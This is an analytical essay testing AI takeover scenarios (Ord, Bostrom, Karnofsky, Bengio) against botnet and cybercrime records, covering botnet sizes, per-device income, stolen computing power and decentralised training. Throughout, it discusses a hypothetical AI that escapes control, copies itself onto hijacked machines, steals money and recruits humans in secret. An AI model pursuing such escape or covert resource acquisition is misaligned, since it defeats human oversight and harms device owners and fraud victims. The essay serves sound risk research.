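# Botnets and cybercrime enterprises as evidence on whether an AI could acquire resources from nothing

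## What do criminals' records have to do with AI?

Cybercrime enterprises are groups that take computers, data or money from other people over the internet, usually for profit and often from another country. They matter to AI risk because in several well-known accounts of how an AI could escape human control, the AI does the same at some stage. This AI starts with no money, legal identity or hardware of its own and, working only online, gathers enough resources to become dangerous before anyone notices. Criminals have attempted much of this for decades, and court files, leaked chat logs and payment records partly show how far they got.

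Cybercrime businesses take a few standard forms. A botnet is a network of devices infected with malware (hostile software) that lets an operator control them remotely without their owners' consent. Operators use botnets to send spam, flood websites with traffic or disguise where a connection comes from. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. In business email compromise, or BEC, an impostor emails a firm and persuades it to send money to the wrong account, for example by posing as a supplier whose bank details have changed. All of these crimes depend on cash-out, the step in which criminals turn the proceeds into money or goods they can use freely.

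### The claim and its proponents

The philosopher Toby Ord ties the claim to crime most directly, in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*. He imagines an AI that gains access to the internet and hides thousands of backup copies of itself on insecure computers. It then takes over millions of unsecured machines to form a botnet, robs the bank accounts it finds there, and recruits human helpers through blackmail, propaganda or payment with the stolen money. By then, Ord writes, it would be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. He sees nothing mysterious in these steps, because "human hackers and criminals have already done all of these things".

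In the last stage, the AI escalates its power, perhaps by taking over most of the world's computers, using stolen computing power to improve its own intelligence, developing new weapons or manipulating the leaders of major states. Ord does not claim a criminal precedent for this stage, so the history of cybercrime can test the first part of his account but provides little evidence about the last. He offers the whole pathway as a lower bound on what is possible, not as a forecast.

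In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the same activities come later in the AI's development. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. They include hacking, "for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure", social manipulation, which would bring it human support, and economic productivity, which would bring it money. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In his scenario the AI first improves itself until it has such skills, and only then prepares in secret and escapes from human control if it needs to. What ordinary thieves have achieved therefore only weakly limits what such an AI could do.

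Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, does not assume superhuman ability. Most of the essay is about a world where people already run hundreds of millions of AIs, each about as capable as a person who works remotely. Those AIs would not have to start from nothing, because companies would have given them their hardware. An appendix considers what could happen if humans kept the number of such AIs small. A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit a few human allies, earn money and acquire more servers. Karnofsky writes that this "could all be done in difficult-to-detect ways", since it might look like a group of people renting machines for quantitative finance. He bases the break-in on the general weakness of computer security. For the later steps, he points out that customers can rent server time without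 appearing in person, so an AI could pose as a customer or work through a human ally.

Karnofsky's loop of money, servers and copies grows only if each copy earns more than it costs to run, after losses to fraud, frozen accounts and shutdowns. The number of copies can then grow exponentially for as long as there is paying work and hardware to rent. Otherwise, the AI stays small or runs out of money, however skilful its first break-in was. Criminal groups face much the same condition, with staff and partners in place of copies.

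In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that an AI on one computer could copy itself onto an arbitrarily large number of others "to which it has access", and that it could do harm without a robot body by manipulating people. The copying depends heavily on how much access the AI can get, and the history of botnets largely shows how much access outsiders have gained to other people's computers.

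*We will be around in 30 years*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that takeover scenarios take an AI's near-omnipotence for granted. It predicted that AI would become extremely powerful and perhaps kill many people, but rejected the idea of a single AI that kills everyone before anyone can respond. One reply made the simplest form of the inference from crime, arguing that humans regularly steal cryptocurrency and carry out ransomware attacks, so a superintelligence would find these crimes much easier. The original poster accepted that a machine might steal cryptocurrency, but doubted that it could be sure nobody was watching, and added that many steps lie between holding the coins and threatening humanity. The response was that discovery hardly matters once an AI has become too powerful, or too widely distributed, for anyone to stop.

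If secrecy matters only up to some threshold, we need to measure how much a hidden group can gather before others discover it, and how much of that it keeps afterward.

### The sceptical reading

The inference that a superintelligence would do far more of what human criminals do holds only where lack of skill limits the criminals. Skill does limit them in some tasks, such as finding software flaws, writing convincing emails and avoiding careless mistakes. Other limits are external. A bank can freeze even a skilled programmer's account, an accomplice can run off with the money, and a firm that can restore its data from backups has less reason to pay a ransom. A more intelligent operator may find ways around some of these obstacles, but greater intelligence does not automatically reduce them.

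The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised the general form of this objection in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom traces humanity's dominance to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replied that a much larger increase had already occurred in humans' animal ancestors without bringing them such power. Bostrom likens a superintelligent machine beside a human to a human beside a mouse; Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant beside a mouse. His argument shows that greater intelligence does not automatically bring greater power. Evidence is still needed to determine at what point extra intelligence would stop helping a thief.

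Opposition may also grow with success. In the same discussion, one participant worried about a trading AI that gathered a significant share of the world's wealth. Another answered that the world would shut its stock markets before it tolerated such dominance by a single actor. This was a political guess without evidence, but a simple projection of early profits leaves out such reactions. A method that works for a small thief may stop working once the losses are large enough for banks, firms and governments to change their habits.

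Commenters on *We will be around in 30 years* also argued that an AI trying to build advanced technology would have to learn from many experiments, most of which would fail, and hide them from people. They had nanotechnology in mind, where the experiments are physical. An AI planning online theft could rehearse more, because it could practise an intrusion on its own copy of a program. It could not test a particular bank's fraud controls or a particular accomplice's loyalty as freely, because each attempt would also give the bank or the accomplice some information.

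### Criminals as a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their results can be used to make a first estimate. A lender assessing a new restaurant can start from the share of restaurants that fail in their first years, then adjust for what is different about this one. The choice of class matters because different classes can give very different first estimates.

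Cybercriminals resemble the AI in the claim more closely than company founders or states do. Most of them start with little and act at a distance through the same networks, while banks, security firms and police work against them. Founders of legal companies also start small, but they can open bank accounts, sign contracts and go to court. States begin with territory, taxes and armies, though they too face determined opponents. Because so many cybercriminals have strong reasons to succeed, somebody has probably already tried most of the obvious methods. North Korea's hackers fit the comparison less neatly, since a state supports and shelters them. Bengio makes a related comparison. He likens a misaligned AI to a company that pollutes and pays the fine because it is smaller than the profit, and he treats criminal organisations as the extreme of the same pattern.

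For the claim that an AI could acquire resources from nothing, a criminal group's success is generally stronger evidence than a failure. If a few people with ordinary skills have stolen a certain sum, then an AI with at least their skills, and the same access to helpers and markets, could plausibly do so too. But an AI might avoid the mistake that made a group fail, so a failure is strong evidence against the claim only if its cause would also have stopped a more capable operator. We therefore need to know why a group failed before counting its failure against the claim. An AI also differs from a gang in ways that could help or hinder it.

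The main weakness of this class is that its best-documented criminals are the ones the authorities caught, because a detailed court file depends on investigators identifying somebody. A group that made a fortune and quietly retired may leave no file, so the surviving record can make criminals look poorer and more careless than the best of them are. This matters for a claim about an AI that nobody notices, because the most relevant cases are the least likely to appear. Police and reporters also concentrate on large operations, while thousands of amateurs who earned next to nothing leave no trace, so famous cases may greatly overstate what an ordinary attempt yields.

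Some evidence does not depend on an arrest. The public ledgers of many cryptocurrencies record payments even when nobody knows who received them, although analysts must still link an address to a crime. Security researchers can count the infected devices in a botnet even if nobody has identified its operator. Some crimes are also harder to hide from their victims than others. A ransomware group has to tell its victim about the attack to get paid, and a firm that falls for BEC will usually find the money missing, but the owner of an infected router may never notice. Unknown cases are therefore a bigger problem for estimates of stolen computing power than for estimates of stolen money, even though many victims of theft tell nobody.

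### Four measures of success

Descriptions of a criminal operation as "huge" can refer to quantities that differ by many orders of magnitude. Four measures help to keep them apart:

- Reach is the number of devices or victims that an operation affects.
- Gross income is the money it receives.
- Retained wealth is the money it keeps and can spend, after partners, launderers and police have taken their shares.
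- Usable compute is the computing power it holds that can run or train an AI.

Computing power is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision that AI uses.

A botnet's reach, gross income, profit and retained wealth can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose an operator infects one million home routers, for a reach of one million. Customers who want to disguise their traffic pay two cents per router per month, so gross income is $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year. Half of that goes to the people who supply the malware and servers and those who handle the cash-out, which leaves a profit of $120,000. Police then seize $80,000, so the operator's retained wealth is $40,000.

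Suppose each router's processor manages 10^9 FLOP/s. A million of them add up to 10^15 FLOP/s on paper, the same as a single H100, but the usable compute is far lower. A home router has too little memory to hold a capable AI model, and if the operator split a model across thousands of household connections, the parts would spend most of their time waiting for each other's results. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky assumes that one AI with human-level ability needs about 10^14 FLOP/s to run, a tenth of the central estimate in the report he draws on. On that assumption, the H100 has enough arithmetic speed to run ten such AIs, while the million routers probably couldn't run even one.

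In the Nautilus excerpt, Ord describes a botnet of millions of machines as "a vast scaling-up of computational resources", which treats reach as if it were usable compute. When his AI then robs the bank accounts on those machines, he also assumes that reach becomes wealth the AI can keep. The AI might manage either step, but the number of infected devices doesn't establish that it would. Karnofsky's single AI needs much less reach, because a few powerful servers and enough income to rent more would do. The most relevant evidence for his version is therefore how much money small groups have kept and what kind of hardware they have held.

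## How large have botnets grown?

Criminals have done better on reach than on the other three measures. Large botnets have between a few hundred thousand and a few million devices, according to counts that try to separate machines from network addresses. Headline figures are often several times higher. The operators' income is much less impressive, with the available estimates suggesting that renting out an infected device brings in roughly 60 cents to $8 a year.

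### How a few people reached millions of devices

A small group could not break into a million machines by hand, so botnet operators look for a weakness that many devices share and write software that exploits it automatically. Each additional victim then takes them almost no extra effort.

Some operators rely on software flaws that computer owners haven't patched. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details, spread through legitimate websites with poor security. Its operators altered the sites so that a visitor's browser also loaded hostile code, which tried to exploit several flaws in turn. Storm, a botnet that sent spam, spread through emails that falsely promised an electronic postcard from a friend. People who downloaded the "postcard software" infected their own computers.

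The 911 S5 botnet spread through free software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, YunHe Wang put his malware in VPN programs, which route a user's traffic through another computer, and allegedly also used services that bundled it with pirated software. Buyers of some Android TV streaming boxes had even less chance of avoiding infection, because the malware behind the BadBox 2.0 botnet came pre-installed, according to Krebs on Security's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026).

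Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected routers, cameras and video recorders that still had their default passwords, and each infected device then searched the internet for more devices to infect. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* traces the outbreak to a single hosting address and gives a doubling time of 76 minutes in the first hours. Antonakakis, April and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that Mirai had infected nearly 65,000 devices after 20 hours. Sixteen doublings from a single device would give about the same number.

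At that rate, Mirai would have passed a million devices about five hours later, but it levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, probably because it had found most of the devices it could log into with its short list of passwords. Restarting a device also removed Mirai from it. Mirai's source code then became public, and competing groups released variants that attacked other weaknesses, including a flaw in home routers. The total number of infected devices peaked at 600,000 in late November, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

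Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that even novice techniques could capture enough weak devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. An AI with ordinary hacking skills could therefore plausibly take over many devices. Mirai grew exponentially at first, but the supply of badly secured devices soon limited its growth, so early exponential growth is a poor basis for a forecast.

### The sizes on record

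The best-known botnets of 2025 were Aisuru and Kimwolf, which specialised in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, where many devices flood a target with traffic until it stops working. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* attributes both to the same group. Akamai, a network company that helped the authorities disrupt them in March 2026, estimates that the botnets controlled one to four million devices. The network operator Arelion puts Aisuru alone at more than 500,000, according to the trade magazine Pipeline.

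The table sets these figures beside older ones. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Botnet and first known activity | Claimed size | What the figure counts | Main use | Income | End or last known state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, by early 2008 | 75,869 seen in a partial view | Infected machines that contacted researchers' relays | Spam | About $3.5 million a year, extrapolated | Still sending spam in April 2008 | Kanich and colleagues, discussed below |
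| Torpig, by 2008 | 182,800 | Machines with distinct identifiers over ten days | Theft of bank details | Stolen data worth $83,000 to $8.3 million in ten days | Operators regained control in February 2009 | Stone-Gross and colleagues |
| Conficker, by early 2009 | 1–10 million | Network addresses | — | — | Researchers were blocking its control domains in 2009 | Stone-Gross and colleagues |
| Mirai, August 2016 | 600,000 at peak | Devices active at the start of an hour | DDoS attacks | — | About 100,000 infections in February 2017 | Antonakakis and colleagues; eSecurity Planet |
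| 911 S5, 2014 | Over 19 million | Network addresses | Proxy rental | About $99 million from 2018 to July 2022, alleged | Arrest and seizures in May 2024 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| BadBox 2.0, by January 2026 | "Vast" | — | — | — | FBI and Google still seeking its operators in January 2026 | Krebs on Security |
| Aisuru, by September 2025 | Over 500,000 | Devices | DDoS attacks | — | Disrupted in March 2026 | Pipeline; Akamai |
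| Kimwolf, by August 2025 | Over 1.8 million | Devices, estimated from network addresses | Proxy rental and DDoS attacks | $88,200 a month from one source, hypothetical | Disrupted in March 2026 | QiAnXin XLab; Akamai |

### Why the counts mislead

Researchers often measure a botnet by counting IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. Many internet providers change a household's address regularly, so one infected computer can appear in the count many times. The count can also be too low, because all the computers in an office may share a single address.

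Stone-Gross and colleagues could measure the difference because they briefly controlled Torpig. Its infected machines looked for their command-and-control server, the computer an operator uses to send orders to a botnet, at web domains that changed according to a formula. The researchers worked out the formula and registered the domains for the coming weeks before the operators did. From 25 January 2009, infected machines reported to the researchers' server. Ten days later, the operators distributed a new version of the malware with a different formula and took the botnet back.

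Each Torpig machine sent an identifier derived mainly from its hard disk. The researchers combined it with other details, such as the operating system version, to tell machines apart. After removing other researchers' test machines, they counted 182,800 infected computers. Over the same ten days they logged 1,247,642 IP addresses, almost seven times as many, including 694 used by a single computer.

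The overcount also varied by country, from fewer than two addresses per machine in the Netherlands to more than 13 in Germany. Counting addresses would have made Italy and Germany look like the worst-affected countries, when the United States had the most infected machines.

Even the corrected total was far more than the operators could use at one time, since only about 48,500 machines were online on average. Counting addresses over a short period gives quite a good estimate of how many machines are online. The number of addresses differed from the number of machines by 1.3% within an hour, but by 36.5% within a day. The error grows over longer periods because the same machines keep returning with new addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues logged Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, more than 90 times the botnet's peak size, so they used hourly counts instead.

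The 19 million figure for 911 S5 is a count of IP addresses associated with a service that ran from 2014 to July 2022. The Department of Justice describes the number of infected computers only as "millions". Torpig's average ratio of addresses to computers would turn 19 million addresses into about 2.8 million computers, while its American and German ratios would give 6.6 million and 1.4 million. These are rough illustrations, and the true number could be lower, since a computer can go through many more addresses in eight years than in the ten days over which Torpig was measured. The FBI's director called 911 S5 "likely the world's largest botnet ever", but the address count can't establish that it had the most machines.

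QiAnXin XLab took over one of Kimwolf's control domains and saw about 2.7 million IP addresses in three days in December 2025, with 1.83 million on the busiest day. It warned that these were not all separate devices, but still estimated more than 1.8 million infections because it controlled only some of Kimwolf's domains and many devices were offline at any given time. If a one-day address count overstated Kimwolf's size as much as it did Torpig's, 1.83 million addresses would mean about 1.2 million devices, so XLab's estimate depends on how many infected devices it did not see. Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies* gives a separate estimate of more than two million devices and about 12 million addresses a week, or about six addresses per device, which is close to the Torpig result.

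*Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026), from the DDoS-protection company Qrator Labs, gives a much larger figure of 13.5 million infected devices for the largest botnet the company tracks, up from 1.33 million a year earlier. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* repeats the claim without explaining how the company counted. A company that filters attacks can easily count the addresses the traffic comes from, but counting the machines behind them is harder. If the 13.5 million are really addresses, Torpig's ratio would imply about two million machines, which is within Akamai's range for Aisuru and Kimwolf together. If they are devices, the botnet was more than three times the top of that range.

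Three months later, the largest botnet in Qrator Labs' *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) had 2.09 million devices. The company said the police operation in March may have caused the fall. The fall could also partly reflect a different botnet ranking first or a change in how the company counted devices. The 13.5 million figure therefore needs independent confirmation before it can support a claim of tenfold growth.

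The evidence that botnets' reach grew steadily over the whole period is weak. Applying Torpig's ratio to Conficker's upper figure of ten million gives about 1.5 million, which is not far from recent estimates for Kimwolf. Attack traffic has grown much more clearly. Mirai's attack on the Krebs on Security website in 2016 exceeded 600 gigabits per second, while Aisuru reached 31.4 terabits per second in December 2025, about 50 times as much. Faster home connections probably explain part of the increase.

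However, attack traffic isn't a reliable measure of how many devices a botnet has. In the first half of 2026, Cloudflare observed a shift from botnet floods towards reflection and amplification, where attackers redirect and multiply their traffic through other people's servers without infecting them.

### What Storm's spam earned

To earn money from a botnet, an operator needs something to sell. The Storm botnet's spam advertised online pharmacies, among other things, and an IBM security specialist claimed that it generated "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) tested such claims in *Spamalytics* by measuring how many emails led to a sale.

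Storm had three levels. Master servers issued instructions, ordinary infected machines sent the emails, and a middle layer of infected machines relayed messages between them. The researchers infected eight computers of their own, which Storm accepted as relays. When instructions for a spam campaign passed through these relays, the researchers replaced the links in the emails with links to harmless websites they had built. They did not add to the volume of spam, because Storm's machines would have sent the same emails through other relays.

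The imitation pharmacy let visitors fill a shopping basket but returned an error message when they clicked "Checkout", so it never collected payment details. The researchers excluded automated visitors, such as security companies' web crawlers. They counted each attempt to check out as a sale, though some of these visitors might have changed their minds or had their cards refused.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the researchers tracked 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted an estimated 83 million, but spam filters stopped many of those from reaching an inbox. The site received 10,522 visits that the researchers attributed to real users, and 28 of these led to an attempted purchase, about one for every 12 million emails sent. The attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

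Kanich and colleagues estimated that their relays handled about 1.5% of Storm's network. From this, they projected revenue of about $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. If Storm had sent this spam all year at the active rate, it would have brought in about $3.5 million. The researchers warned that the projection was uncertain because it rested on so few sales. Even so, it was far below millions of dollars a day.

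Profit would have been smaller still, because the researchers thought the pharmacy business probably kept about half of the revenue. Each million emails brought in about $8, while hiring someone to send them would have cost nearly $80. The campaign therefore made sense only if its organisers could send spam much more cheaply, most likely by running the botnet themselves. Kanich and colleagues found some evidence that they did, including nearly identical patterns of recipients in the pharmacy emails and the emails that spread Storm.

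Storm was much better at finding new machines than at finding customers, so it could grow large while its sales stayed modest. In one of the postcard campaigns, about one email in 265,000 led someone to run the program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one. They estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day to the real botnet.

### From spam to proxy rental

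Sending spam also quickly made an infected machine less useful. Of the Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a shared blacklist of spam sources. Half of those added during the study were listed within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions. Mail providers that used the list could then refuse mail from those machines.

A household connection that isn't on a spam blocklist can be worth more as a disguise. A residential proxy is an infected or enrolled home device rented out so that a customer's traffic seems to come from that home. A fraudster abroad can then look like a local customer to a bank or shop. The device only passes traffic along, which takes little computing power, and the operator can rent it out repeatedly. The Torpig botnet already had this potential in 2009, when Stone-Gross and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of its 10,000 most active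 addresses were on a spam blocklist.

Kimwolf shows how important this business had become by 2025. QiAnXin XLab found that 96.5% of the commands it tracked told infected devices to act as proxies, while the rest ordered DDoS attacks. The botnet gained many of its devices through existing residential proxy networks, according to Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm*. Its operators also used Discord and Telegram to sell access for attacks, priced by the attack's size and duration.

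The share of commands doesn't show how much of Kimwolf's income came from proxies, because one attack might earn more than thousands of proxy commands do. Command counts also vary with the counting method. XLab recorded 1.7 billion attack commands in three days in November 2025, whereas the court documents that Akamai cites attribute only about 25,000 to Kimwolf in total. XLab thought the November burst might have been a display of strength.

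Around the end of October 2025, one of Kimwolf's control domains overtook Google at the top of Cloudflare's ranking of the most popular domains. Researchers could see that somebody was operating on a very large scale, though the owners of the infected TV boxes may have noticed nothing.

### Income per device

911 S5 gives the best indication of what a large proxy business can earn, although the figures are allegations from an indictment. Prosecutors say Wang ran the service on about 150 dedicated servers and received about $99 million from 2018 to July 2022, or $1.8 million a month. That is about $5 for each of the 19 million addresses over the whole period, or a little over $1 per address a year.

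The income per computer was probably higher. If there were 2.8 million computers, as estimated from Torpig's average ratio, it would be about $35 over the period, or less than $8 a year. Both averages are imprecise because the address count begins in 2014 and the income figure in 2018. They are also averages of gross income, from which Wang would have had to pay for servers and for distributing his malware.

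Wang's customers could make far more than he did. The Department of Justice links 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to 911 S5 addresses, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. Wang's alleged income was less than 2% of that. But using a proxy did not guarantee that a fraud would work. In another scheme, customers placed $5.5 million in orders with an online store for the US military, and fraud controls and investigators reduced the loss to about $254,000.

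Wang also did not keep everything he received. When the authorities arrested him in May 2024, they seized assets worth about $30 million and identified another $30 million that they could seek to confiscate. The total is about 60% of his alleged income, although some of the assets, which included property in several countries, may have changed in value since he bought them.

Kimwolf's estimated income is lower, but covers only one source. Its operators installed software from ByteConnect, a company that offers to pay app developers for their users' bandwidth. A calculator on the company's website showed earnings of $490 a month for 10,000 users if 70% of them agreed to take part. XLab applied the same rate to 1.8 million devices and got $88,200 a month, or about 60 cents per device per year. This hypothetical figure relies on advertised prices and assumes that the software ran successfully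 across the whole botnet. Kimwolf's operators also made money from other proxy sales, fraudulent app installations and attacks.

Stealing information from infected computers may pay much better than renting them out. In ten days, Torpig sent Stone-Gross and colleagues the login details for 8,310 accounts at financial institutions and 1,660 payment card numbers. At black-market prices reported by the security company Symantec, the data was worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million, or roughly 45 cents to $45 per infected machine. The range is wide because a stolen bank login could sell for $10 to $1,000. Both figures are estimates of what other criminals might have paid for the data, and those buyers would still have had to get money out of the accounts.

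## How much computing power can be stolen?

The botnets described so far sold connections, attacks and stolen data, all of which require little processing power from infected devices. An AI that wanted to run or train on stolen hardware would need much more. Household devices have little of the processing power that large AI models require, and most of what they have is hard to use. Thieves have recently done better by stealing access to data centres, although the provider can cut them off at any time.

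### Household devices against a data centre

A botnet of ten million Android streaming boxes would be several times as large as the better-supported estimates for any recent botnet. If each box ran at 20 to 50 billion FLOP/s, a rough assumption for cheap hardware, the combined total would be 2 to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, nominally equal to 200 to 500 H100s.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a very large number of examples. The largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the group's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Running non-stop at full speed, the streaming boxes would need 32 to 79 years to do as much arithmetic.

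Home PCs are much faster, especially those with graphics cards for gaming. Suppose a botnet has five million PCs, an ordinary one manages 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and one with a gaming card manages 2 × 10^13. The total then depends mainly on how many victims play games:

| Hardware | FLOP/s | Equivalent in H100s | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million streaming boxes | 2–5 × 10^17 | 200–500 | 32–79 years |
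| Five million PCs, none with gaming cards | 2.5 × 10^18 | 2,500 | 6 years |
| Five million PCs, 10% with gaming cards | 1.2 × 10^19 | 12,000 | 16 months |
| Five million PCs, 30% with gaming cards | 3.2 × 10^19 | 32,000 | 6 months |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2,400 | 6.5 years |
| Leading AI data centre, late 2025 | 3 × 10^20 | 300,000 | 19 days |

The data-centre figure comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which also puts the largest sites of the time, such as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. AI companies have kept building since then, so the gap has probably widened. The comparison also overstates the botnets' relative computing power. Epoch AI's figure assumes that data-centre chips train at only 30% of their theoretical speed because they spend much of their time waiting, whereas the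 household figures assume that every processor runs at full speed.

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move using volunteers' computers, provides a check on these assumptions. At its 2020 peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Gensyn's *GPT@home* puts the number of volunteer devices at two million, which makes the average about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s per device. At that average, five million PCs would equal about 6,000 H100s. People who volunteer their computers for science probably own better ones than most, so the two higher estimates in the table require victims with unusually powerful computers.

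These totals are small compared with the computing power of a modern data centre, but comparable to that of data centres a few years ago. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at Folding@home's peak would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar in scale to the training of GPT-4. If only arithmetic speed mattered, a large botnet of PCs could train a model of that generation.

### Why most of that power is unusable

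A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run or train the model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes even after heavy compression, while a cheap streaming box has a few gigabytes of memory and a typical gaming card has 8 to 24. Training takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the computer also has to store the adjustments to each weight.

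Operators can split training between machines, but then the machines have to exchange data. In the simplest method, every machine holds a full copy of the model, learns from its own share of the examples and sends its adjustments to the others after each step. Epoch AI applies this method to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, assuming a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and training requires some 235,000 of them, so the run would last about 5,000 years. For each exchange to finish within ten minutes, the model could have no more than about 600 million weights.

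People also switch their computers off. If only about a quarter of the five million PCs were online at a time, as with Torpig, the estimate that assumes 10% have gaming cards would fall from the equivalent of 12,000 H100s to about 3,200. Losing machines disrupts training more than it disrupts sending spam, because ordinary training software stops when a single machine drops out. Even in a data centre, Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

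Finally, heavy use is easier to notice. An infected TV box that relays traffic still plays films, but a processor running at full capacity makes a computer hot, noisy and slow. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) points out that malware that mines cryptocurrency has the same problem. Some of this malware was written to run only while the computer was otherwise idle, which makes the owner less likely to notice but also reduces the computing power obtained.

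### Running a model is easier than training one

Copies of a trained model can work on different tasks without exchanging data. If each infected machine can hold a whole model, slow connections and machines suddenly going offline matter much less, because losing one machine interrupts only its own task.

Some training methods already take advantage of this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and its developers use the scores to adjust its weights. The attempts can happen anywhere, while a central group of machines makes the adjustments. The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way in 2025. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and the machines producing attempts used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the weights. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes the same division of labour using consumer Macs,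 which downloaded new weights and uploaded their attempts but never needed data from each other. The model's success rate on problems not used in training rose from 29% to 63%.

When a model is too big for one machine, the operator has to spread it across several, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through all of them in turn. Suppose a 35-gigabyte model runs on streaming boxes that can each spare one gigabyte, with a 28-millisecond delay between boxes. The 35 boxes would take roughly four to eight seconds to produce each token, so a page of text would take an hour or more. Five gaming cards with eight gigabytes each could hold the same model and produce several tokens per second, which is slow but usable.

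A botnet of gaming PCs could run many copies of a small or medium-sized model, though the largest models need far more memory than a gaming PC has. An AI that wanted more workers would gain more from running models on stolen PCs than from using the PCs for training. It could replicate itself this way only if its own weights were small enough to fit and it had managed to copy them.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

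Several companies are trying to make training practical outside data centres. Their results show how far the communication problem can be reduced with better methods, and what hardware those methods still need.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a network of home computers. From 14 May to 23 June 2026, the company Pluralis trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on machines that volunteers contributed over the internet. Agora divides the model's layers into seven stages. Each machine computes one stage and passes the result on, so no machine needs enough memory for the whole model. The software compresses these results about a hundredfold. Machines with the same stage average 5% of their weights in the background every 20 steps, which keeps them roughly in agreement without stopping to exchange everything at every step.

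The training run worked despite 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The network was 63% as efficient as H100s in a data centre, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in the usual way. But the run used only 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days, an average of about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which nine H100s could deliver at full speed. Training Grok 4 took about 16,000 times as much computation.

The volunteers' machines were also more powerful than typical home computers. Each needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Half of the 330 machines had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which suggests servers or expensive workstations. No more than about 60 contributed at once, and Pluralis supplied another 44, including every machine for the first and last stages. An earlier Pluralis run, which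 trained a slightly smaller model of 7.5 billion weights, involved over 1,700 consumer-grade graphics processors.

Larger models have required more powerful hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights over connections of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. The model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Anyone could join, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are faster than the H100. An average of 17 participants contributed at a time. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

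The company Macrocosmos has tried training a model with 100 billion weights while requiring less from each participant. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes splitting the model across 48 A100 chips, an older Nvidia design, each on a separate machine. The system trained at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data-centre system. However, all 48 chips were in data centres, with a median upload speed of 856 megabits per second, and the company stopped after two days because of the cost. By then the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used for Covenant-72B, so the test showed that the system worked but did not produce a finished model.

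Epoch AI concludes that training at the largest scale over the internet is probably technically feasible, though it becomes less efficient as more participants join. In one set of experiments, going from one participant to eight wasted about a third of the computing power, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much arithmetic as a data centre. Developers could compensate by using more hardware or training for longer. The computing power used in projects that train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading AI models. At those rates, the projects would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade because they would have to attract far more hardware than they have so far.

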